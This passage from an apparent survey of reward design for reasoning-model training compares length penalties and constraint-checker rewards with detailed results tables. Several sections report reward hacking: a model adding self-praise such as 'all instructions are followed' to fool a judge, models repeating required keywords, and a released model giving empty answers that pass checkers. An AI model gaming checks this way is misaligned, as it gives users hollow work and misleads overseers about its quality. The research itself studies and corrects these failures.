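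On mathematics, the average length was within about 3% of the requested length, but overshoots and undershoots cancel out in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts both, was 18%, and more training reduced it to 10%. On reasoning and general-knowledge tests from outside the training data, the average error was 20% to 40%.

Controlling length this way reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. The exact version scored about 1% below the same model trained without length requests, and L1-Max matched that model. An earlier method, S1, cut the reasoning off at the limit or inserted the word "Wait" to prolong it. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 beat S1 by 20 to 25 percentage points.

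Developers took up the idea quickly. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training with both rewards, using five fixed budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. More recent models tend to take an effort level instead of a token count. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three reasoning modes, each trained with its own length penalty and context window. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an effort scale that runs up to 100, with a length penalty that weakens as the requested effort rises. Training covered only a few levels, but the model interpolates between them, and DeepSeek's public service offers 50, 75 and 100. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the effort setting fixes a token budget. Responses that run out of budget get no reward for correctness, and a linear penalty favours the shorter of two equally correct solutions.

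Requesting a token count suits someone with a fixed budget, but users rarely know how many tokens an unsolved problem needs. An effort level is relative to the task, as *ORBIT* (2026) points out. The model still has to be trained to follow either kind of request. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics problems when prompted to think for 256, and 735 when prompted to think for 1,024.

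### A comparison of eleven reward designs

L1 penalises answers for being too short as well as too long. Most length penalties work in only one direction and can lead to length collapse. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which designs collapse and why. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 15,000 mathematics problems with 11 reward designs. Every run used GRPO with groups of 16 for 1,200 steps, and only the reward design changed.

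Their general formula, leaving out a bonus for correct formatting, is

reward = c + α × c × (1 − ℓ/L) − β × (1 − c) × (1 − ℓ/L)

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens and L is the limit of 8,192. The α term is a bonus for short correct answers. With α = 0.3, a correct answer of 2,048 tokens scores 1.225 and one of 6,144 scores 1.075. The β term applies only to wrong answers.

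The cleanest comparison keeps α at 0.3 and changes only β. Each table cell gives MATH-500 accuracy and the average number of tokens.

| Training step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 |
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
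| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

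One run with no length term on wrong answers ended at 84.4% and used 59% fewer tokens, but another run of the same design collapsed to 59.6%. All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01, a thirtieth of the bonus for short correct answers.

At step 400, the four runs that later collapsed had cut between 30% and 50% of the tokens and lost at most two percentage points of accuracy. A developer who saved regular checkpoints could have kept one of those models. Lee and colleagues also found a warning sign, the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. This share stayed below 0.35 in stable runs, but in collapsing runs it passed 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell.

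### Why the runs collapsed

Lee and colleagues argue that applying the length penalty to wrong answers teaches the model to make those answers shorter, until it no longer reasons at useful length. When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, only length separates their scores, and normalisation brings the penalty up to full strength even at a weight of 0.01. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the penalty adds a slight but constant pressure towards shorter answers.

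The evidence that the term causes collapse is thin. All three runs with the term collapsed, but so did one of the two without it. Even if the term had no effect, there would be a 40% chance that the one run to avoid collapse was a run without it. The appendix reports no further seeds and describes each result as coming from a single training run unless otherwise stated. Elsewhere the paper counts eight collapses in eight cases with a continuous length term on wrong answers, and one in six among the other designs. These 14 cases come from 11 designs, and the appendix gives formulas for only nine.

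The printed formula and the paper's analysis also disagree on the sign of the length term for wrong answers. As printed, with β = 0.10, the term takes about 0.088 from a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and only 0.027 from one of 6,000, so it favours longer wrong answers. The analysis assumes that a wrong answer earns −β × length, which favours shorter ones. The experimenters may well have used the printed sign, since it also appears in both of the paper's lists of formulas. The results fit it too, since the run with the largest β was the slowest to shorten, still averaging 2,912 tokens at step 600, against 1,598 for the run with the smallest. With one run per weight, though, this could be chance.

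If the printed formulas are right, only one of the nine designs favours shorter wrong answers. It subtracts 0.3 × ℓ/L from every response's reward, and it collapsed to 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens. GRPO-LEAD, an earlier published design, also collapsed, to 55.8% accuracy and 1,005 tokens, even though it gives every wrong answer a flat −1 regardless of length.

The mathematical argument needs correcting as well. Lee and colleagues write that the advantage grows without limit as the lengths in an all-wrong group become equal. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 however small the difference, as their own proposition first states. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed √15, or about 3.87. What grows is the sensitivity to small differences. Two wrong answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens get advantages of +1 and −1, and so do two of 1,000 and 1,001. The second pair contains almost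 no information about useful brevity, but training pushes just as hard. (The tiny constant in the denominator eventually damps this.)

The bonus for short correct answers seems a more likely cause of the collapses in the table, because all five runs had it. It can also act at full strength far more often. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 answers are correct in 44% of groups. Length then accounts for all the variation in scores, and the weight of 0.3 cancels. All-wrong groups are much rarer, making up 2.8% of groups at a solve rate of 20% and practically none at 70%.

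Lee and colleagues accept that shortening correct answers too much can cause collapse, and they use this to explain why the run without a term on wrong answers failed. But that run and the one with β = 0.01 were almost identical between steps 400 and 800, so too much shortening could explain both runs.

Li and colleagues provide independent evidence that a length penalty can reduce accuracy even when it applies only to correct answers. They tested Arora and Zanette's method, which divides each correct answer's excess length by the spread of lengths in its group. After 800 steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 60.5% on MATH-500, against 87.2% with plain GRPO, while its AIME score hardly changed. On easy problems the lengths are nearly equal, so dividing by their spread turns a few extra tokens into a large penalty. In one example, the model answered a problem about rotating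 a complex number with a single garbled line and got it wrong.

Penalising only correct answers is still sensible, for the simpler reason that on problems the model never solves, a penalty on every response can teach it only to give shorter wrong answers. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) shows what can happen when all responses are penalised in a different task, generating queries for a recommender system. Training on quality alone raised the quality score from 65.5% to 73.2%, but the typical reasoning grew from 52 to 62 tokens. With a length penalty on all responses, quality first reached 72.8% with only 6 tokens of reasoning. Then the share of outputs with any written reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality dropped to 64.8%, slightly below its starting score.

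### A length reward that eases off

The remedy that Lee and colleagues propose is ACOER, short for Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward. A wrong answer gets no length term. A correct one earns

1 + α × g(ℓ/B), where g(x) = log(1 + 5(1 − x)) / log 6

B is a moving budget, equal to 85% of the recent average length of correct answers but never less than 512 tokens. If correct answers have recently averaged 4,000 tokens, the budget is 3,400. A correct answer of 1,700 tokens then gets about 70% of the maximum bonus, and one exactly at the budget gets none. The budget shrinks as the model's answers get shorter. The bonus also grows more slowly as an answer approaches zero length, so cutting the first tokens from an answer at the budget adds about six times as much to the bonus as cutting the last.

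The bonus weight α starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% at each adjustment, up to a maximum of 0.50. If average accuracy has dropped by at least two percentage points over the past 100 steps, α shrinks by 5% instead, which undoes between two and three increases.

The logarithm in the printed formula is undefined once an answer exceeds 1.2 times the budget, which is only 2% above the recent average length. Many correct answers will be longer than that, so the code must limit the ratio somewhere. Because of the cancellation, the brake on α can ease the pressure to shorten answers only on problems where the group contains some wrong answers.

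Even so, the results were good. The table compares the model before training with ACOER after 1,200 steps.

| Benchmark | Before: accuracy / tokens | ACOER: accuracy / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.4% / 2,134 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% / 7,958 | 78.1% / 3,509 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% / 13,298 | 36.7% / 8,922 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% / 9,579 | 55.3% / 5,177 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the apparent gain there is two more correct answers. Within MATH-500, token use fell 79% on the easiest problems with no loss of accuracy, but on the hardest problems it fell 53% and accuracy dropped from 78.4% to 74.6%. Some of the saving would have happened anyway, since GRPO with no length term reached 88.8% with 4,091 tokens, a cut of 26%.

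Lee and colleagues tested ACOER on one small model and report a single run, which did not collapse. The simpler design with β = 0 collapsed in one run but not in another, so one run without a collapse is weak evidence of how often ACOER would collapse. They acknowledge that they couldn't do enough runs to measure this.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Li and colleagues propose Group Relative Reward Rescaling, which multiplies the reward by a length factor:

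new reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With a penalty weight of α = 0.33, a correct answer of average length scores 0.75, one half as long scores 0.86, and one twice as long scores 0.60. A wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so a group of only wrong answers does not push the model towards shorter responses. When a length penalty was subtracted from the reward for every response instead, responses shortened rapidly and performance fell at every weight tested.

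Li and colleagues show in an appendix that when every reward is 0 or 1, multiplying the reward by a length term is equivalent to subtracting a suitable penalty from correct answers only. The choice between multiplying and subtracting then matters less than whether the length term applies to wrong answers. Their method also measures length against the group's average rather than its spread, which avoids the oversensitivity of Arora and Zanette's method on easy problems.

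Li and colleagues choose the weight, α, by running a short trial. They take the largest value at which a correct answer of average length almost always scores at least the group's average, for instance in 99.9% of groups. Longer correct answers still get a negative advantage when nearly the whole group is correct. If every answer is correct, the shape of the length factor puts even an answer of average length below the group's average score, so they drop those groups from training. This also removes the groups in which the weight would have cancelled out.

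Here are the results for the seven-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | Rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4% / 13,213 | 57.1% / 11,079 | 60.1% / 7,923 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4% / 14,032 | 44.7% / 12,540 | 46.9% / 8,582 |
| MATH-500 | 92.1% / 3,994 | 92.1% / 5,006 | 94.0% / 1,764 |

On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the model trained with the rescaled reward scored 41.6% using 7,504 tokens, while the one trained with GRPO scored 42.4% using 10,956. Li and colleagues suggest that mathematics accuracy improved because shorter answers concentrate the reward on the steps that matter. This explanation is plausible because GRPO spreads one advantage over every token, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

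Some methods shorten answers much further. DLER, which Li and colleagues used for comparison, needed only 3,272 tokens on AIME 2024 but scored 49.5%. Raising α to 1.0 in their own method also gave much shorter answers, with smaller gains in accuracy. Lowering α below 0.33 gave longer answers and no consistent improvement.

### Different budgets for easy and hard problems

Any single length limit is too loose for some problems and too tight for others. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026) similarly objects that uniform pressure to shorten reasoning discourages useful exploration as much as redundant checking. A developer can instead set a separate limit for each problem, or weaken the penalty when the model often fails.

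*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses the second approach. Its penalty applies only in a buffer zone just below the maximum length, where it increases linearly with response length. For correct answers, the penalty has less weight on problems the model solves less often, which leaves more room for reasoning on hard problems. Wrong answers in the buffer zone are also penalised, with the penalty scaled by a fixed factor. Once every response is short enough to stay out of the zone, the penalty no longer encourages shorter responses.

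The same reasoning may explain why Lee and colleagues found that flat penalties for crossing a length threshold were largely stable. When all the sampled responses are under the threshold, none is penalised, so length doesn't affect their relative scores. Lee and colleagues attribute the stability to the reward having no slope, but GRPO uses only the scores of the sampled responses, not the slope of the reward.

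*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) sets a fixed budget for each problem before training and alternates between phases with a length penalty and phases without one, which let the model explore longer solutions again. The penalty also follows the rule of staying below 1.

Giving each problem its own length budget can provide more training signal than one limit for all, but it doesn't guarantee a better model. *The Halt Vector* (2026) compared the two approaches on 3,000 problems, with eight saved attempts at each. With one limit, about 52% of the problems provided no training signal because every attempt got the same score. That fell to about 1% when the experimenters set each budget at the 30th percentile of the lengths of that problem's own correct answers. In actual training, though, a plain penalty with the same limit everywhere beat every version with individual budgets on AMC, another mathematics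 competition. It scored 80.3%, but cut the reasoning by only 5.9%. Developers should test this simple version for comparison before adding individual budgets.

Changing which responses the model trains on can also shorten its answers, without changing the reward. *QLPO* (2026) takes length into account when sampling responses, and cut Qwen2.5-3B's answers on a set of difficult science questions from 2,225 to 721 tokens. It is designed to preserve accuracy rather than to make answers as short as possible.

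### Writing without an answer key

For an essay or a piece of advice, the reward is a graded score from a learned reward model or a judge, and these often give longer text higher scores. The extra text may also contain useful detail, so the developer can't treat it all as waste.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on chat with a learned reward model. With GRPO alone, the average answer on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests, grew from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens, and the score rose from 66.6 to 85.8. The score on AlpacaEval, which they adjusted for length, fell from 40.1 to 33.9, so much of the apparent improvement on Arena-Hard probably came from longer answers. With the rescaled reward, the model scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard with an average answer of 1,377 tokens, and its AlpacaEval score rose to 44.1.

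They also tried to imitate an answer key by applying the length penalty only to responses above a chosen quality score. Every threshold they tried did worse than GRPO and made the responses too short. Multiplying the quality score by a length factor is smoother, since length matters more as quality rises, but it can still rank a worse response above a better one. For example, if one response scores 0.80 with 1,500 tokens and another scores 0.78 with 500, rescaling with α = 0.3 changes the scores to 0.55 and 0.68. If these two responses make up the group, training discourages the better one.

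Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often this happens. They applied the rescaling formula, with a weight of α = 0.3, to saved responses with quality scores from three sources. The advantage changed sign for 11.73% of responses on average, but for only 0.30% when they first converted the same scores to 0 or 1. Li and colleagues had used a far smaller weight for chat, 0.00133, which would leave the two responses in the example in their original order. Weng and colleagues tried a range of weights and used 0.3 for their main comparison because it shortened responses by about a third.

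Their own method, QGLAS, keeps length out of the reward. It works like this:

1. The training procedure computes each response's advantage from quality alone.
2. It averages the lengths of the responses with a positive advantage.
3. Among those responses, it adds a bonus to the advantage of any that are shorter than this average. All the others keep the advantage they had.

The brevity bonus can therefore make training favour a good response more strongly, but it can't change whether training encourages or discourages a response. The bonus is larger when the favoured responses are close in quality and smaller when one is clearly better. In the example with two responses, only the better one has a positive advantage, so neither gets a bonus and training still favours the better one.

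The table gives average scores over tests of instruction following, difficult requests and creative writing. "Quality only" means reinforcement learning with no length control.

| Training method | Qwen3-4B: score / tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash: score / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.46 / 3,792 | 42.95 / 6,571 |
| Quality only | 32.04 / 4,207 | 60.30 / 7,199 |
| Rescaled reward, α = 0.3 for Qwen3-4B | 29.20 / 2,824 | 55.14 / 4,780 |
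| QGLAS | 32.28 / 2,845 | 60.03 / 4,904 |

The Qwen3-4B results are averages over three training runs, which makes them more reliable than most comparisons of length rewards. The results for the larger GLM model come from one run per method.

Reversed signs explain part of the difference. When Weng and colleagues used the rescaled reward but set the advantage to zero wherever its sign had changed, Qwen3-4B kept 86.8% of the improvement from quality-only training, up from 75.5% but still below the 102.0% it kept with QGLAS. Adjusting the size of the bonus also mattered. A version of QGLAS with a fixed bonus never changed a sign but kept only 82.0%.

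### Choosing a length reward

L1's reward is useful when users need to control the length themselves, because it penalises answers that are too short as well as those that are too long. After 700 training steps, the model's accuracy was close to that of the unconstrained model, even though the length term also applied to wrong answers. The random length targets probably helped, because no single short length could suit every request. An effort setting is easier to use but doesn't guarantee a particular number of tokens.

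For tasks with an answer key, the multiplicative reward has the broadest support. Li and colleagues tested it on two model sizes, in mathematics and programming, and it usually matched or beat plain GRPO on accuracy. A length bonus for correct answers alone is easier to add to an existing reward. Lee and colleagues found that it can save more than half the tokens, but also that two runs of the same design can end nearly 25 percentage points apart. In the same experiments, ACOER made the largest cut at almost unchanged accuracy. Its moving budget and accuracy check are reasonable precautions, but it needs to be tested in repeated runs and on larger models before a developer can rely on it.

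Subtracting a length penalty from every response is the riskiest choice when correctness is the only other reward. It can work when another part of the reward encourages longer responses. Yu and colleagues rewarded their audio model for meeting a list of criteria about its reasoning, and without a length penalty the reasoning kept growing. When they added a linear length penalty to every response, right or wrong, the length stabilised. The same penalty would probably have made matters worse in their run that rewarded only correct answers, where the reasoning was already disappearing.

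QGLAS is the best-supported method for cutting about a third of the tokens on graded writing tasks, but it depends on a sound quality score. If the reward model scores padded responses higher, those responses get the positive advantages, and QGLAS will only favour the shorter ones among them.

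## Penalising ignored instructions

A length limit is only one of the constraints that users put on an answer. They also ask for a language, a format or particular words, and an outcome reward for mathematics depends on none of these. To measure the effect, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems. Each problem comes with one, two or three constraints that a short program can check, such as a ban on commas or a set closing sentence. MathIF has two scores for instruction adherence:

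- Hard accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response meets every constraint.
- Soft accuracy is the share of its constraints that a response meets, averaged over all prompts.

A response that meets two of three constraints scores 0 for hard accuracy and 0.67 for soft accuracy. Neither score depends on whether the mathematics is right.

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and an outcome reward. Its average accuracy on separate mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.59% to 28.39%, but its hard accuracy on MathIF fell from 15.95% to 10.48% (67 prompts to 44). Xu attributes this fall to an incomplete reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already specialised in mathematics, improved from 20.68% to 32.61% on the benchmarks, while its hard accuracy fell from 9.76% to 7.85%, a loss of eight prompts. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B lost two prompts. Losses that small could be due to chance,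 so the evidence that this kind of training seriously harms instruction-following comes mainly from Qwen2.5-7B.

Long reasoning seems to be part of the cause. Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it reached 19.05% hard accuracy and 28.73% on mathematics. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, hard accuracy was lower, at 14.29%, and the mathematics score was higher, at 39.82%. They suggest that long reasoning puts too much distance between the instruction and the answer. In line with this, repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning, which requires no training, raised Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy from 43.81% to 59.29%, although the share of problems it solved fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

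### Newer measurements

A model's reasoning can improve without its adherence to instructions getting worse. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics and tested it on 290 of the MathIF prompts. The share it solved rose from 35.9% to 47.2%, while its hard accuracy barely changed, from 25.0% to 25.3%.

Reasoning at the time of use also has mixed effects on how well models follow instructions. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that writing out reasoning can make them worse at it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for leading models of the time, using 1,645 prompts with constraints written by human experts. With more thinking, the share of prompts on which Gemini 2.5 Pro met every constraint rose from 60.9% to 68.4%, and GPT-5's share rose from 75.5%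 to 77.9%. Their developers had probably trained these models both to reason and to follow instructions, so the results don't contradict what Fu and colleagues saw when training rewarded only correct answers.

Models follow instructions much less often in their reasoning than in their final answers. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, gave six open models 300 questions, each with one instruction. The instruction applied to the final answer in one condition and to the reasoning in the other. The models followed it 57.3% of the time in the answer but only 15.6% of the time in the reasoning. No model wrote its reasoning in capital letters or in JSON, a structured data format, when asked to. Training GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on synthetic examples of compliant reasoning raised its adherence score for reasoning from 11% to 27%. A reward that checks only the final answer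 can't correct this failure, because it scores compliant and non-compliant reasoning the same.

### Checkers and judges

Many constraints are easy to turn into a reward, because a program can count words, look for a keyword or identify a language. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) attached several constraints to each training prompt, wrote a checking function for each type and added up the weighted results. They wanted to know whether training on some constraints helps with others. Many models scored above 80% on IFEval, a popular benchmark with 25 types of constraint, but leading models scored below 50% on IFBench, their new benchmark with 58 other types.

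Training with the checkers also helped somewhat with new types of constraint. Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, went from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data. On IFBench, where all the types were new to it, it went from 25.5% to 44.6%. Varying the number of constraints per prompt and the values they took helped. A model trained only on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits below 20 than one trained on the whole range. A penalty for broken constraints can therefore improve how well a model follows constraints that nobody wrote a checker for, but less reliably.

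Other constraints, such as a friendly tone, need a language-model judge. *VerIF* (2025) combines a judge with programs. Without the judge, the trained model's scores fell by 8 to 13 points on three benchmarks. Without the programs, its IFEval score fell from 84.5% to 76.2%, but its CFBench score rose from 72% to 73%.

Judges are easier to fool. He and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with a judge that checked each response against a list of criteria, and the model began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. They trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also added two criteria to every list, one against odd additions such as self-praise and one against responses that break off. These criteria are effectively a reactive penalty term. He and colleagues report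 that the criteria fixed the problem, but they judged this by reading responses and did not measure a rate.

### One prompt with three constraints

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and wants an answer that has fewer than 100 words, contains no commas, and ends with "Any other questions?" The reward can be all-or-nothing, where a response earns 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, or it can give partial credit, one third for each constraint met. The table shows both rewards and the resulting GRPO advantages for a group of four responses.

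| Response | Constraints met | All-or-nothing: reward / advantage | Partial credit: reward / advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: sound explanation, no faults | 3 | 1 / +1.00 | 1 / +0.90 |
| Q: sound explanation with one comma | 2 | 0 / −1.00 | 0.67 / −0.30 |
| R: sound explanation, 150 words, several commas | 1 | 0 / −1.00 | 0.33 / −1.51 |
| S: the closing question and nothing else | 3 | 1 / +1.00 | 1 / +0.90 |

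Partial credit is the same as a penalty of one third for each broken constraint. All-or-nothing scoring takes away the whole reward for the first broken constraint and nothing for the rest, so Q and R tie.

An all-or-nothing reward works only if the model sometimes meets every constraint. A group of responses provides no training signal if none of them fully complies. If the model meets each constraint half the time, independently of the others, this happens in 34% of groups of eight responses to a prompt with three constraints, and in 88% with six. Partial credit still provides a signal in such groups, but it can reinforce a response that breaks a constraint. In a group of two responses like Q and two like R, Q's advantage is +1 even though its comma breaks a constraint.

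He et al. compared all-or-nothing rewards with partial credit. Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF rose from 51.4% to 58.1% with all-or-nothing rewards and to 53.6% with partial credit. They report an average of 55.7% for an equal mix of the two, but the three category scores in the same row average 52.8%, which would make the mix the worst of the three designs. All-or-nothing rewards had an advantage here because AdvancedIF scores responses the same way. The model also already met every constraint on about half the prompts, so it probably had plenty of successes to learn from. Partial credit may be a better starting point for a weaker model or longer lists of constraints.

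### Full marks for an empty answer

Response S earns as much as P under both designs, because no checker tests whether the response explains anything. In practice, one of Pyatkin and colleagues' trained models, given a pricing problem and a list of required keywords, wrote the keywords over and over. As Tülu's adherence improved, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. For responses that met some constraints, the researchers tried adding 1 to the reward if a learned reward model also scored the response highly, and subtracting 0.5 if it did not. This brought the AlpacaEval score back up to 31.6, but the IFBench score ended at only about 30%, so most of the improvement on new constraints was lost.

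Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same problem in released models. They used IFBench's checkers to measure how often responses met their constraints, and language-model judges to rate how well they answered the request, from 1 to 10. When a prompt required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full marks from the checker. The judges gave this answer 2.00, while the model's answer to the same request without the constraint got 9.33.

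They also compared three pairs of released OLMo 3 models, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it in each pair. In all three pairs, the later model met more constraints but gave worse answers. OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also included other tasks, so this comparison can't show that the constraint checkers caused the worse answers.

Their own training runs are better evidence. They trained five model configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on about 95,000 prompts with partial credit for constraints. On average, the share of IFBench prompts with every constraint met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Some loss of quality might be expected when a model starts obeying constraints, because some constraints make a good answer harder to write. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already met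 the constraints before training and so had no adherence to gain.

### CALIF

Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF, uses the model from before training as a rough test of whether a response addresses the request. That model can calculate how likely the response is given the request without its constraints. "Any other questions?" is a very unlikely reply to a question about the sky, whereas a normal explanation is fairly likely, even one without commas.

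Before training starts, the original model writes one response to each prompt with its constraints and another without them. The procedure then calculates the average log-probability per token of both, given the request alone. The constrained response sets a lower bound and the unconstrained one an upper bound. During training, a new response earns:

- the checkers' reward alone, if its average log-probability is below the lower bound;
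- the checkers' reward plus 0.1, if it is between the bounds and the response meets at least one constraint;
- nothing at all, if it is above the upper bound.

The upper bound is there because the most predictable text is often repetitive. The table gives results for Qwen3-1.7B on IFBench, including results for versions of the method with parts removed.

| Training | All constraints met | Quality (1–10) | Average tokens |
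|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Checkers plus a bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

The simple likelihood bonus was a first attempt to penalise one kind of reward hacking, but it led to another, in which the model wrote long, repetitive responses. The upper bound was added afterwards to fix this.

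CALIF's bonus is small next to the reward for meeting constraints, and in a mixed group it can't stop training from reinforcing an empty answer. If P, Q and R in the earlier example all get the bonus and S doesn't, S's advantage under partial credit falls from +0.90 to +0.68. S gets a negative advantage only once most responses in the group meet the constraints. At that point, GRPO's normalisation scales the bonus up to full strength, whatever its size. This may be why quality held up with every bonus Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.0.

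Averaged over the five configurations, CALIF raised adherence to 34.64% and quality slightly, to 4.59. Adherence rose less than half as much as it did with the checkers alone, but many of the extra successes under the checkers were poor answers. On three other benchmarks, which also judge the content of a response, models trained with CALIF beat the originals on 40 of 45 measures, compared with only 14 for models trained with the checkers alone.

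As an alternative to CALIF, Yoon and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as a judge and gave the same bonus to responses it rated above average. For Tülu 3 8B, this led to higher quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but lower adherence (26.89% against 29.78%). The training judge used the same instructions as the final evaluation, which probably inflated this method's quality score. CALIF has the practical advantage of needing no second model. However, it depends on the original model answering the request well when there are no constraints, and it can cancel the reward for a good answer that happens to be more predictable than the one sampled for comparison.

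### Training on one checker at a time

Users want a correct answer that also follows their instructions. Wei and colleagues tested whether training a model for one preserves the other. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B-Base with a checker for mathematical answers and another with constraint checkers, using an all-or-nothing reward. The table shows how often a response was correct, how often it met all its constraints, and how often it did both. In ReasonIF, the constraints apply to the reasoning.

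| Training | MathIF: correct | Constraints met | Both | ReasonIF: correct | Constraints met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% | 46.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| Mathematics | 47.2% | 25.3% | 11.8% | 52.2% | 23.5% | 12.6% |
| Constraints | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% | 43.8% | 39.1% | 17.1% |

Wei and colleagues stress that a gain in one skill is only partly reflected in the share of responses that show both. After mathematics training, the rates for the two skills are 47.2% and 25.3%. If the two skills were independent, 11.9% of responses would show both, and the measured share is 11.8%. There is therefore little sign here that being correct makes a response less likely to follow instructions. The joint rate is low because both rates are low and training raised only one of them.

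Averages like these can hide a loss that matters for later training. A model can learn only from successes that appear in its sampled responses, so Wei and colleagues also counted how many prompts it got right at least once in 32 attempts. After mathematics training, the average success rate on IFEval rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share of prompts with at least one success fell by 9.8 points. The model had become more consistent, which included failing all 32 attempts on more prompts. They call this change in the set of successes the model can reach "support reshaping".

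Constraint training harmed the model's mathematics more. The model increasingly started with an answer instead of working towards it, and it solved fewer competition problems however many attempts it was given. It solved more when Wei and colleagues made it begin step by step, so it hadn't simply lost the ability. At the end of training, a separate judge classified 73.5% of the responses that passed the constraint checkers as relying on shortcuts, which agrees with what Yoon and colleagues saw.

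Training on the two goals in sequence didn't solve the problem. When mathematics training followed constraint training, the share of problems with both right and wrong responses fell from 33.6% to 1.6% within 20 steps, which left almost nothing for GRPO to learn from. When the order was reversed, the model lost much of its improvement in mathematics. A strong KL penalty largely prevented this loss but gave the smallest improvement in adherence. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

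The most direct approach seems to be rewarding correctness and adherence to instructions in the same response, but none of the tested remedies did this. A developer could attach constraints to mathematics problems and score each response on both, normalising the two rewards separately so that neither dominates. The model in the table initially achieved both in 9.4% of its MathIF responses, so it would have had some successes to learn from.

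### The language of the reasoning

An outcome reward does not distinguish reasoning that mixes languages from reasoning that keeps to one. DeepSeek-R1's language reward does, through a form of partial credit. This reward may also have had a lasting effect on how the model follows instructions. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 obeyed every request to reason in a particular language but, like the other models, never reasoned in capitals or JSON when asked. This fits the idea that a penalty fixes only the fault it targets, though the other models also followed language requests better than requests for capitals or JSON.

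Counting the words in the right language doesn't measure whether they make sense. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study reasoning that drifts away from ordinary human usage. As a mild example, they quote "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", a sentence in the style of Anthropic's Claude models that means "Only owners can merge". Every word is English, so a reward like DeepSeek's would give it the highest score.

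They define language drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, and prove three results about it. Training on a fixed set of worked examples keeps drift below a finite limit, because the model has to keep imitating the examples. Training with an outcome reward sets no such limit, because the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answer correct. Finally, any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

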